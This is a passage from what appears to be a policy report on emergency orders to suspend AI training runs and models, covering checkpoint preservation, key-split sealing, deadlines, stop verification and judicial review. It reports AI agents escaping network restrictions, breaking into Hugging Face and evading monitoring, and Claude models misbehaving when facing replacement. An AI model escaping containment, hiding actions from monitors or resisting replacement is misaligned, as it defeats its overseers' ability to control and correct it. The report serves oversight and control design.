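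Hardware attestation lets a machine prove what it is running. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret key from the manufacturer, which they use to sign a statement about their firmware and settings, and an outsider can check the signature. The statement doesn't normally cover a model's weights, so the software that loads the weights would have to add a hash of them, and a trusted part of the machine would have to confirm that that software was genuine.

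Like any hash, attestation can't identify an altered copy, and it covers only the machines that take part. Officials would probably find it most useful for checking a company that wants to cooperate. If Company B had already shown an auditor that Lantern was its own work, attestation could prove that the service still ran those weights, without another inspection.

### What a result can justify

Zhang and colleagues warn that Stemma's scores should not be the only basis for enforcement. In the search of 10,000 services, a flag is a good reason to investigate a company further, but not to close it.

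| Evidence against Lantern | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| A flag from Stemma or next-token agreement | A demand for the file hashes, and then for a test of the weights |
| The same flag, and an attack traced to Company B | A short stop while engineers test the weights |
| A very small p-value from the weights | A shutdown, if Harbour 3 has no public ancestor that could explain the link |
| Matching hashes for the files that Lantern has loaded | A shutdown |

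The second row is different because officials already had reason to suspect this particular company. If they thought there was an even chance that Lantern was Harbour 3, a flag from Stemma would raise the probability to about 99%. Without a flag, it would fall to about 11%, which might still be too high to ignore during an attack on hospitals.

Demanding the weights also burdens an innocent company, because they may be its most valuable secret. Company B may not have to hand them over. An engineer can run the test on its premises, or take away only the summary that Tang and colleagues' method produces, which is smaller than a typical photograph. Before sending the order, a US official would need to check whether the inspection is a search that requires a warrant.

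The order to Company B could read:

> By 12:00 UTC on 8 December 2026, send the Department the SHA-256 hash of every weight file that Lantern loads. Do not change or delete these files until the Department tells you in writing that its checks are complete. If any hash matches one in Annex 1, stop Lantern immediately. If none matches, allow the Department's engineer to run the test in Annex 2 on your machines by 18:00 UTC the same day. The engineer will not copy the weights. If you believe that Lantern and the listed model share a public ancestor, name that ancestor before the test begins. You may keep Lantern running during the test, but if the p-value is below one in a billion, you must stop Lantern within an hour.

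Paragraph 5 lets Company B explain an innocent link before it loses its service. The engineer could then also compare Lantern with that ancestor, and the official could ask Company A for the training record that might settle the matter.

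## Choosing whether checkpoints are kept or deleted

The order to Company B forbids it to delete Lantern's files while officials check them. Officials who order a training run stopped must likewise decide whether the company keeps or deletes its checkpoints. Company A could use saved checkpoints to resume the run as soon as it has chips, but deleting them would prevent anyone from studying the model, or restoring it if the order turns out to be a mistake.

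### What a checkpoint holds

Company A's one trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, at 2 bytes each. Training software usually also keeps a more precise copy of each weight, at 4 bytes, because small adjustments would otherwise be lost in rounding. It also keeps two running averages of each weight's recent adjustments, at 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes. *LLMTailor* (2026) similarly reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

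An official can't recognise a checkpoint by its size alone, because the number of bytes stored per parameter varies by format. The software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) leaves out the 2-byte copy and stores 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.0 terabytes for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. The *HobbyLM* checkpoints took about 8.5 bytes per parameter.

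| What Company A still has | Size | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| A full checkpoint | 14 terabytes | Resume the run where it stopped |
| The weights | 2 terabytes | Run the model, fine-tune it, or continue training less smoothly |
| The weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | Run the model |
| The training software and data | Varies | Train the model again from the beginning |

*LLMTailor* warns that training can become unstable if it resumes without the running averages. Losing them is more an inconvenience than a barrier, since many people have trained published models further using only the weights.

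Developers often save separate files for resuming training and for running the model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that saved 923 gigabytes for resuming training and about 225 gigabytes of weights for serving and testing the model. If an order required that developer to delete its "training checkpoints" but did not mention the smaller files, the developer could keep a working model.

### How developers save checkpoints

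In a large run, each chip saves the part of the model it holds, so one checkpoint may consist of thousands of files. If Company A's storage can write 200 gigabytes a second, saving 14 terabytes takes 70 seconds. Saving the same amount to a single drive at 3.5 gigabytes a second, the speed *BitSnap* (2025) uses for a fast drive, would take over an hour.

The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to pause training until the save is complete. Many developers instead copy the data to memory and write it to storage in the background. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training pauses for 30 to 60 seconds with the simple method and under a second with a background save. But a background save can fail if someone cuts the power before it finishes. In *FlashNext-RL*, the background save of the weights took 132.5 seconds. An order that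 allows five minutes for a save in progress to finish would usually prevent an incomplete checkpoint.

An abrupt stop costs a company little if its checkpoints are kept. If Company A's 24,000 chips stop 30 minutes after the last save, the company loses 12,000 chip-hours of work, worth $36,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Deleting every checkpoint on day 130 would destroy about 75 million chip-hours of work, worth about $225 million.

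Whether 30 minutes is realistic depends on how often a developer saves, which few of them publish. The BigScience project, which trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022, saved every three hours. An old engineering rule gives a rough idea for other runs:

time between saves = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

*BitSnap* reports that the training of Llama 3.1 crashed eight times a day. If each save takes 70 seconds, the rule gives an interval of about 20 minutes between saves. For Meta's older OPT model, *BitSnap* reports two crashes a day, which lengthens the interval to about 41 minutes. Saving in the background delays training less, so checkpoints can be saved more often.

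If Company A saved a checkpoint every 20 minutes, it would have made 9,360 by day 130, filling 131 petabytes. Developers therefore delete most old checkpoints, usually automatically. An order to preserve checkpoints has to require developers to turn off automatic deletion, or the software may accidentally destroy evidence.

Some systems also save different parts of a model at different times. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes software that saves fast-changing layers more often than slow-changing ones and, after a failure, assembles a complete model from the latest save of each layer. An order to keep only "the most recent checkpoint" could leave a developer who uses such software with an incomplete model, so referring to every file needed to restore the model is safer.

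### Reasons to keep them

Checkpoints are evidence of what a developer built and when. Suppose Company A says it stopped as soon as tests showed that its model could break into hospital computers. Investigators could run the same tests on older checkpoints to find out whether the ability had appeared weeks earlier. A deletion order would destroy that evidence, which might benefit a developer that had ignored the signs.

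Safety researchers also need access to the model when they investigate an incident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR called for independent investigations in which outsiders could run the models involved and examine their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI discovering that its own models were responsible. Routine deletion during that time could have removed some of the evidence before anyone knew it was needed.

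Officials can also be wrong to order a suspension. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported a wave of criticism within two days of the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the government lifted the order, Anthropic could restore Fable 5 the next day because it still had the weights. If the order had required deleting them, Anthropic would have had to train the model again.

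Destroying a model also raises questions of property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but courts have sometimes let officials destroy dangerous property in an emergency without paying. A freeze can also cost a company a lot, but the company still has its model when the freeze ends. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which generally favours business, asked whether an earlier deletion order destroyed the company's intellectual property rights or only one use of them.

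### Reasons to delete them

A stored model can be stolen. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief could copy Company A's 2 terabytes of weights in under three minutes. Each extra copy gives thieves another place to break into, and a foreign government could bribe or threaten any engineer with access.

The developer may also be tempted to resume. A checkpoint lets it restart within minutes of finding chips, instead of training for another 130 days on all 24,000 chips. Deletion only delays the developer, though, because better training methods would probably let Company A match the model much faster a year later. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI companies that train on material they had no right to use, similarly argues that deleting the data may not remove the advantage it gave if the company still has the same training software and the models derived from the data.

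The best argument for deletion applies to a model too dangerous to run even once, perhaps because it can design a pandemic virus. Nobody can undo the theft of such a model, but a developer can eventually retrain one that officials deleted by mistake. After deletion, test results and training records would still provide some evidence about the model. The argument depends on officials being right about the danger, and they are least likely to be sure in the first hours of an emergency.

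### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has repeatedly made companies delete AI models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement or, often in copyright cases, model destruction, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024).

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition automatically for most users, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement covered the photos and "Affected Work Product", which the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information, so nobody had to work out how much the photos had contributed to each model. A suspension order could use "in whole or in part" to cover merged and fine-tuned models.

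FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion requirement an "important course correction". According to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, he contrasted it with settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but neither had to give up algorithms built with the data.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about an app that collected health information from children as young as eight. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc and WW International Inc*. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) lists Amazon's Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid among the other companies that had to delete models.

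The FTC checked compliance mainly by making companies take responsibility for what they told it. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and send a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. WW and Kurbo had the same deadline and the same duty, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022). Everalbum also had to:

- send a sworn compliance report after a year
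- produce records within 10 days of a request
- let officials interview any staff who agreed to it

FTC staff could also pose as customers. After the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, asked for more openness, the FTC promised to publish the compliance report, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. But the settlement did not require an independent search of Everalbum's machines for remaining copies.

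These cases are only a partial model for an emergency. The FTC acted because the companies had allegedly collected data unlawfully, not because the models were dangerous, and a 90-day deadline for deletion would give a thief ample time to steal the checkpoints. Everalbum also agreed to the order and gave up its right to challenge it in court. A developer that fought a deletion order would raise questions that these settlements did not resolve.

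Deletion also works badly once a model is public. According to *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024), it is unknown how the FTC would treat a company ordered to delete a model it had openly released.

A narrower remedy would remove only the dangerous ability. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a similar method for removing the effects of unwanted data. A developer trains separate sub-models on different parts of its data and averages them, so it can later drop the sub-model trained on the unwanted part. Company A would have had to build its model this way from the start, and hacking ability probably wouldn't come from a single part of the data.

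### Orders and promises to preserve

A company that is in a US lawsuit, or expects to be sued, generally has to keep relevant evidence (a "litigation hold"). Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. If someone might sue over Company A's model, the checkpoints may well count as evidence.

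The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows how broad a duty to preserve data can be. On 13 May 2025 a federal judge told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by Willison. Days later she declined to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

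OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. It stored the logs in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The judge later clarified that the order excluded the business product ChatGPT Enterprise.

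OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving new logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. A suspension order could likewise end the duty to preserve new records before the duty to keep old ones.

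Logs did matter in the case. In March 2026 the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected articles and books (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic voluntarily pledged to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on older models, some users' attachment to them, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. More speculatively, Anthropic wrote that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired. It retired Claude Opus 3 under this policy in January 2026, according to *An update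 on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights would not protect an unfinished model that nobody uses, and a lawful deletion order would presumably override it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that the pledge also ends if the company ceases to exist, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. An official who orders preservation also has to plan for bankruptcy, since a suspended developer may run out of money.

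The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company that received an emergency shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of its operation. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Deletion isn't among the measures the bill lists for the government to order. The bill also doesn't mention the rest of a checkpoint, so a company could arguably delete the running averages while keeping the weights.

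### Freezing and sealing the files

Officials can order a developer to encrypt checkpoints and restrict access to them, rather than simply leaving them with the developer or destroying them on the first day. OpenAI (2026) described doing this with an internal research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". That keeps the evidence and makes the model harder to misuse. But OpenAI controlled the whole process, and a government that distrusted a developer would want someone else to share control.

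For Company A, sealing the files would take several steps:

1. Freeze the files, so that nobody can load, change, copy or delete them.
2. List every copy, with its location, its hash and the people who can reach it.
3. Encrypt two copies and move them to separate storage with no network connection.
4. Record the hashes of the encrypted files as well.
5. Split the key among several holders.
6. Delete the spare copies, so that there are fewer to steal.

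A simple version of key splitting uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. An engineer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, then gives Company A the point (1, 10), a court the point (2, 13) and an independent custodian the point (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One holder alone can't, because lines in every direction pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

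With this arrangement, Company A can't open the files secretly, and losing one share doesn't destroy the model, but Company A and the custodian could open the files without the court. Requiring all three shares would prevent this, but then losing any one share would amount to deletion. Requiring two of the three shares is probably better if the custodian is trustworthy, because the files are also in storage that Company A doesn't control.

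Some developers already divide control over access to model weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that staff need approval from several people to reach the storage that contains them, and that the permission expires. This protects against one dishonest employee, but not against a decision by the company's leaders.

AI agents must also have no access to the storage. The *AI Kill Switch Act* treats a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights as a case of lost control. Engineers who normally use AI agents to manage the storage should do this work themselves.

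The order to Company A could add:

> (1) Before you stop job 7731, let any save in progress finish, but wait no longer than five minutes. (2) Turn off every process that automatically deletes, overwrites or copies the job's files. (3) By 18:00 UTC on 9 December 2026, send the Department a list of every copy of every checkpoint from the job, including backups and exported weights, with its location and SHA-256 hash. (4) Under the supervision of the Department's engineer, encrypt two copies of each checkpoint, move them to the sites in Annex 1 and give the key shares to the holders named there. (5) When the Department confirms in writing that the sealed copies are complete, delete all other copies. (6) Do not open or delete the sealed copies unless the court orders it after hearing from you and the Department.

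The orders to the providers should continue to block access to the files, except for this supervised work. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing two copies of one 14-terabyte checkpoint costs $560 a month, so the storage cost is no reason to rush the hearing.

Deleting everything immediately makes sense only if officials can't secure the files in time. If a thief is copying them over the network, cutting the connection is faster than deleting them. If armed attackers are about to enter the building, staff should delete the copies there, preferably after confirming that a sealed copy exists elsewhere.

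### Why deletion is hard to prove

A matching hash can prove that a file exists, but not that it is the only copy. Company A's checkpoints could be at three providers, in backups, on a tester's machine or in a customised version. Many cloud storage services copy files to several buildings automatically, and some keep old versions for weeks after a customer deletes them. A provider may be unable to recognise a copy that the customer encrypted.

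Ordinary deletion may also leave the data in place. To save space, the software in *FlashNext-RL* wrote some unchanging parts of the model once and linked them into every later checkpoint. If an engineer deletes one of these checkpoints, the shared parts stay on the disk as long as another checkpoint links to them.

| Evidence of deletion | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| A sworn statement from the developer | A lie, or a copy the signer didn't know about |
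| Each provider's deletion records | Copies at other providers or on the developer's own machines |
| An inspection of the storage | Machines that nobody disclosed |
| Destruction of the only key | Copies from before encryption, and copies of the key |

Destroying the key is the most useful of these when a developer has encrypted its checkpoints from the beginning. It makes every copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups, without anyone having to find them. If the developer encrypted the model only after the order, destroying the key still makes the encrypted copies unreadable, but it doesn't affect an unencrypted copy that an engineer took home.

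Officials should therefore collect the list of copies before they order any deletion, and compare it with the providers' records of who read or copied the files. Deleting first would destroy some of the information they need. Even then, they can reasonably conclude only that the known copies are gone, since unknown copies of the model may remain.

### When a duty to keep meets an order to delete

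Suppose newspapers are suing Company A for training a model on their articles, and the court has ordered the company to preserve the model. If the government then orders the company to delete all copies, it can't obey both orders and could be penalized for whichever one it breaks.

The FTC's order to Everalbum let the company keep material that a court, another law or a government agency required it to keep, but the company had to describe the material and give the exact legal reason in a sworn statement. Within 30 days after that reason ended, it had to delete the material and send another sworn statement.

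This rule suits photographs better than a dangerous model, because it leaves the material with the company. A developer that wanted to keep its model could also cite almost any lawsuit as a reason. A suspension order should allow the exception only for a sealed copy outside the developer's control. Officials should tell the court hearing the lawsuit about the order before anyone deletes anything. The judge might decide that the newspapers need only the training records and test results, or that their expert can examine the sealed model under supervision before it is deleted.

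## Setting deadlines, confirming the stop and ending the order

A company can often stop a job within seconds, but obeying a suspension order takes longer. Someone has to check that the order is genuine, work out what it requires, find the target, and afterwards look for copies elsewhere. A single deadline would be too short for some of these steps and too long for others. The order about Company A's checkpoints already sets separate deadlines for some tasks, allowing five minutes for a save in progress and two days for a list of copies.

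### The stages of compliance

A company that receives an order has six things to do:

1. Receive the order and check that it is genuine.
2. Read it and decide what it requires.
3. Find the target.
4. Stop it.
5. Look for copies and restarts elsewhere.
6. Report back.

The first two stages depend mostly on preparation. With a known contact and a clear order they might take 15 minutes, while a company whose lawyers have never seen such an order could spend most of a day on them. The next three depend on the target. These are rough estimates for a company with good records:

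| Target | Finding it | Stopping it | Looking for copies and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training job named by number | Seconds | Seconds, or minutes if a save has to finish | Hours to days |
| A customer's accounts | Minutes | Minutes | Days, if the customer may use other names |
| A cluster | Minutes, with a current rack list | Minutes remotely, an hour or more by hand | Hours to days |
| A model on its developer's own service | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Days, for other clouds and customers' versions |
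| Published weights | Hours, for the main hosting sites | Minutes at each site | No end point |

A report can come in parts. The company can confirm the stop within minutes and send the list of copies days later.

### How fast OpenAI can stop a model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses if it no longer has it. The delay arises because that software relies on stored permissions for a short time before checking again. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system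 works again.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but the company's customer services have separate shutdown arrangements. Refusing requests for output would stop reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce answers as it trains. A model's first long training run doesn't depend on such requests, so OpenAI presumably needs another way to stop that run.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or program has decided to stop the job. On Sunday, 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it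 didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

People can also wrongly decide not to stop a system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents moving through its network, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face 23 days later. Its responders must now pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to The Next Web (2026). Senator John Kennedy's proposed AI Emergency Button Act would leave the shutdown switch with the companies. This avoids the delay of checking an outside order, but it relies on the kind of judgement that OpenAI's staff got wrong in June.

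| Stop | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Decision to end of output | Up to 35 seconds (promised) |
| UK AI Security Institute, 28 July | Detection to containment of an OpenAI model under test, as OpenAI reported | About an hour |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Alert to manual stop | About two and a half hours |
| Anthropic, 12 June | Commerce's letter to loss of public access | About four and a half hours |

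### What OpenAI paused in September

After the September incident, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and running those models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a broader description from a post by OpenAI's Micah Carroll, "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped". If a government order left the same ambiguity, an engineer would not know whether chatting with one of the models without tools was allowed. The order would also need to list the "most capable" models.

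OpenAI decided to end the pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before training resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident and planned to replace it with a fresh run.

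The conditions were specific enough to test, but OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them. Earlier in the year, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found flaws in its internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

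### Deadlines in other laws

The EU's regulation on terrorist content online gives a hosting company one hour to remove an item after it receives an order. If the order contains an obvious error or too little information, the company must tell the authority, and the hour starts once the authority has corrected the order. Except in emergencies, an authority must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending a company its first order. These rules reserve the hour for the removal itself and settle much of the first two stages in advance.

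Italy's Piracy Shield, which disrupted Google Drive in 2024, gives internet providers 30 minutes to block an address. Sommese and colleagues (2025) found in *90th Minute* that the system had affected hundreds of legitimate websites. Whoever requests a block therefore has to check, before the 30 minutes begin, who else uses the address.

A one-hour deadline is realistic for a training job that an order identifies by number, because the provider can look up the job much as a host looks up a web address. It works poorly for a model that thousands of customers use, because the company would have to either miss the deadline or cut off every customer, as Anthropic did in June.

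### Staged deadlines for Company A

Suppose officials send their orders at 17:00 UTC on 7 December 2026. Company A's training run is job 7731, and its previous model is Harbour 3. The earlier draft required Company A to stop Harbour 3 and every modified version on its machines by 18:00. A staged version could give customers slightly longer:

| Target | Who acts | Deadline (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Job 7731 | Company A, Provider X and Provider Y | 18:00 on 7 December |
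| Harbour 3 on Company A's own site | Company A | 18:00 on 7 December |
| Harbour 3 on the two clouds | Each cloud | 20:00 on 7 December |
| Customers' fine-tuned versions | Company A and each cloud | 12:00 on 8 December |
| Stored copies | Company A and the providers | Freeze by 18:00 on 7 December, list by 18:00 on 9 December |
| Provider Z, abroad | Company A remotely, then Provider Z under its own government's order | 18:00 on 7 December for Company A; a date agreed with the foreign government for Provider Z |

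The extra 18 hours for fine-tuned versions give a hospital time to ask for an exemption or switch to another model. An attacker could use those hours too, so the order should bar new users and new fine-tuned versions starting at 18:00 on the first day. If one of these versions is already attacking someone, the official should order it stopped at once.

Company A may refuse to stop the part of its run at Provider Z, and the foreign government may need three days to act. In that time, Provider Z's 4,000 chips would do as much training as the whole run does in 12 hours. That much extra training is tolerable in most cases if the foreign government freezes the checkpoint early.

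### Confirming that the target has stopped

The September incident shows why an official shouldn't accept a stop command as proof that the compute has stopped. Each way of checking misses different things.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | When the job ended, and who ended it | A restart under another number, or a falsified log |
| Power readings | That the chips are no longer working hard | A small job, or one moved to another site |
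| Network readings | That data has stopped flowing to other sites | Training inside one cluster |
| Inspection | Which machines are off, and what the others are running | Machines that nobody shows the inspector |
| Test queries | That a service refuses requests for the model | Internal use, and the same model under another name |

Power readings work best for large jobs. If Provider X's 12,000 chips are H100s, their servers use up to about 15.3 megawatts. A hidden job on 500 of them would use about 0.64 megawatts, or about 4% of the total, which could look like ordinary variation on the building's meter. A high reading doesn't prove disobedience, because Provider X may have rented the freed chips to someone else. Comparing each rack's readings with the customer list would settle most of these doubts.

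Network readings must cover a long enough period to confirm a stop. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for about 38 minutes between data exchanges, so an inspector who watched a similar run for 15 minutes might see no traffic.

Test queries can wrongly suggest that a model has stopped or that it is still running. A refusal may apply only to the tester's account or country. An answer may come from a different model, because some services redirect requests, as Fable 5 redirected requests to Opus 4.8.

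Logs are useful only if officials can get them. When members of Congress asked OpenAI about its incidents, the company answered some of their questions but did not send the logs, The Next Web reported. A suspension order should therefore require them expressly:

> 1. Within 10 minutes of stopping job 7731, send the duty officer the job log and a list of everything now running on the same racks.
> 2. Send power readings for each of those racks every hour for the next 24 hours.
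> 3. Allow the Department's engineer to inspect the racks at any time until this order ends.

Provider X can produce the first two items without looking at any customer's code. Officials can check Harbour 3 by buying ordinary accounts in several regions and sending test queries at irregular times.

### Drills, contacts and forged orders

OpenAI discovered during a real incident that its automatic stop didn't work. A drill could have revealed the fault on a harmless job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's later arrangements. Under these, monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

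In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told California officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works, Stan reported. The UK amendment NC12 would also have required exercises. A useful drill would start with an unannounced message to the night shift and time every stage, because testing only the switch leaves out the people who have to decide. Interrupting all 12,000 chips at Provider X for 10 minutes would cost only about $6,000 at $3 per chip-hour, and most drills could use a much smaller job.

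Both sides need a contact who answers at any hour. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, and OpenAI's agent got online on a Sunday.

A rival could forge an order to halt a training run, and a criminal could forge one to disable a hospital's software. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. The hackers used compromised police email accounts, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed the forgery.

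The first order drafted for Provider X told the engineer to call the duty officer "on the number below", where a forger would put an accomplice's number. The engineer should instead call a number the provider already has on file and ask the officer to confirm the order's reference number. A digital signature also helps, though someone could steal the signing key.

If nobody answers the call, the right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing Company A's whole run for an hour wastes about $72,000 of chip time and harms few other people, so the providers could pause first and keep calling. They should wait for confirmation before shutting down a hospital's service, unless engineers can see an attack coming from that service. No company should delete anything on an unconfirmed order.

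### Expiry and extension

The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied "until further notice". Other emergency powers have fixed time limits. Under Rule 65(b), a US federal judge can restrain someone without notice for at most 14 days, and can extend the order for the same period for good cause, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. Emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after 30 days, or within about a week if Parliament doesn't approve them.

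An expiry date alone does not keep a measure temporary. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Such emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and this one was still in force more than 45 years later. Officials have reason to keep renewing a suspension, because they will be blamed if they lift it shortly before a disaster, while customers bear most of the harm if it lasts too long.

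Someone other than the official who issued the order should decide on long extensions. At $3 per chip-hour, 24,000 idle chips cost about $1.7 million a day, so 14 days could cost Company A about $24 million. The order could read:

> 1. This order ends at 18:00 UTC on 21 December 2026.
> 2. The Department may extend it once, by up to 14 days, if it gives Company A new written evidence of the danger. Only the court may extend it after that.
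> 3. When this order ends, the key holders must return the sealed checkpoints to Company A, unless the court has ordered them to keep the checkpoints longer.

Without the third paragraph, Company A could legally resume job 7731 once the order ended, but it would have nothing to resume it from, because the earlier order barred anyone from opening the sealed files without the court's permission.

A fixed end date also gives a developer a reason to wait for the order to expire instead of correcting the problem. The official can ask the court for more time, but should do so several days before the order ends. Otherwise, the run could restart while the judge is still considering the request.

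### Conditions for release and partial release

An order should end early if the developer removes the danger. It should state a condition that can be tested, such as "when the evaluator named in Annex 3 can no longer get the model to break into the test hospital network", rather than "when the model is safe", which nobody can prove. Company A then knows what to work on, and a judge can see whether it has succeeded. A model may pass one test and fail a similar one, so the evaluator should keep some of the test cases secret.

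This works better for a fault in safeguards than for a dangerous ability in the weights, which the developer may be unable to remove. If several attempts fail, officials should ask lawmakers or a court for a lasting restriction instead of renewing an emergency order.

OpenAI has lifted some pauses on its own work in steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in unwanted ways. The company wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it ended a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning but kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

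Company A's release could follow the same pattern. With the court's permission, its engineers could first test one sealed checkpoint on 500 chips with no internet connection. If the evaluator is satisfied, the run could resume at Provider X alone, with a new test every week, and later at all three providers. Each step should have its own condition and a date by which officials must decide. Otherwise a partial release could become a permanent limit without anyone justifying it.

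### Review by a court

A judge can rarely rule before a one-hour deadline passes. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a national one-hour content removal rule partly for this reason. Hosts had to comply before a court could hear their challenge, or face prison and a fine of up to €250,000. In 2022 the Council upheld a French law applying the EU's one-hour rule. That law requires a court to decide a host's challenge within 72 hours.

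A suspension law could use the same compromise, in which the company stops first and gets a quick hearing afterwards. The company would need the official's reasons in time to answer them. If some of the reasons are secret, the judge could see them in full and give the company a summary. Co-tenants should also be able to apply for a hearing, because Company A has little reason to argue for the hospital.

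Short orders can end before a court reviews them. For example, Commerce lifted the June controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued. US courts sometimes hear a case after an order has ended if the same dispute is likely to recur and would again end too soon for a ruling, but a company can't count on that. The law could let courts rule on expired orders. It could also count repeated orders against the same target as one, so that an official couldn't avoid the 28-day limit by letting an order lapse and reissuing it.
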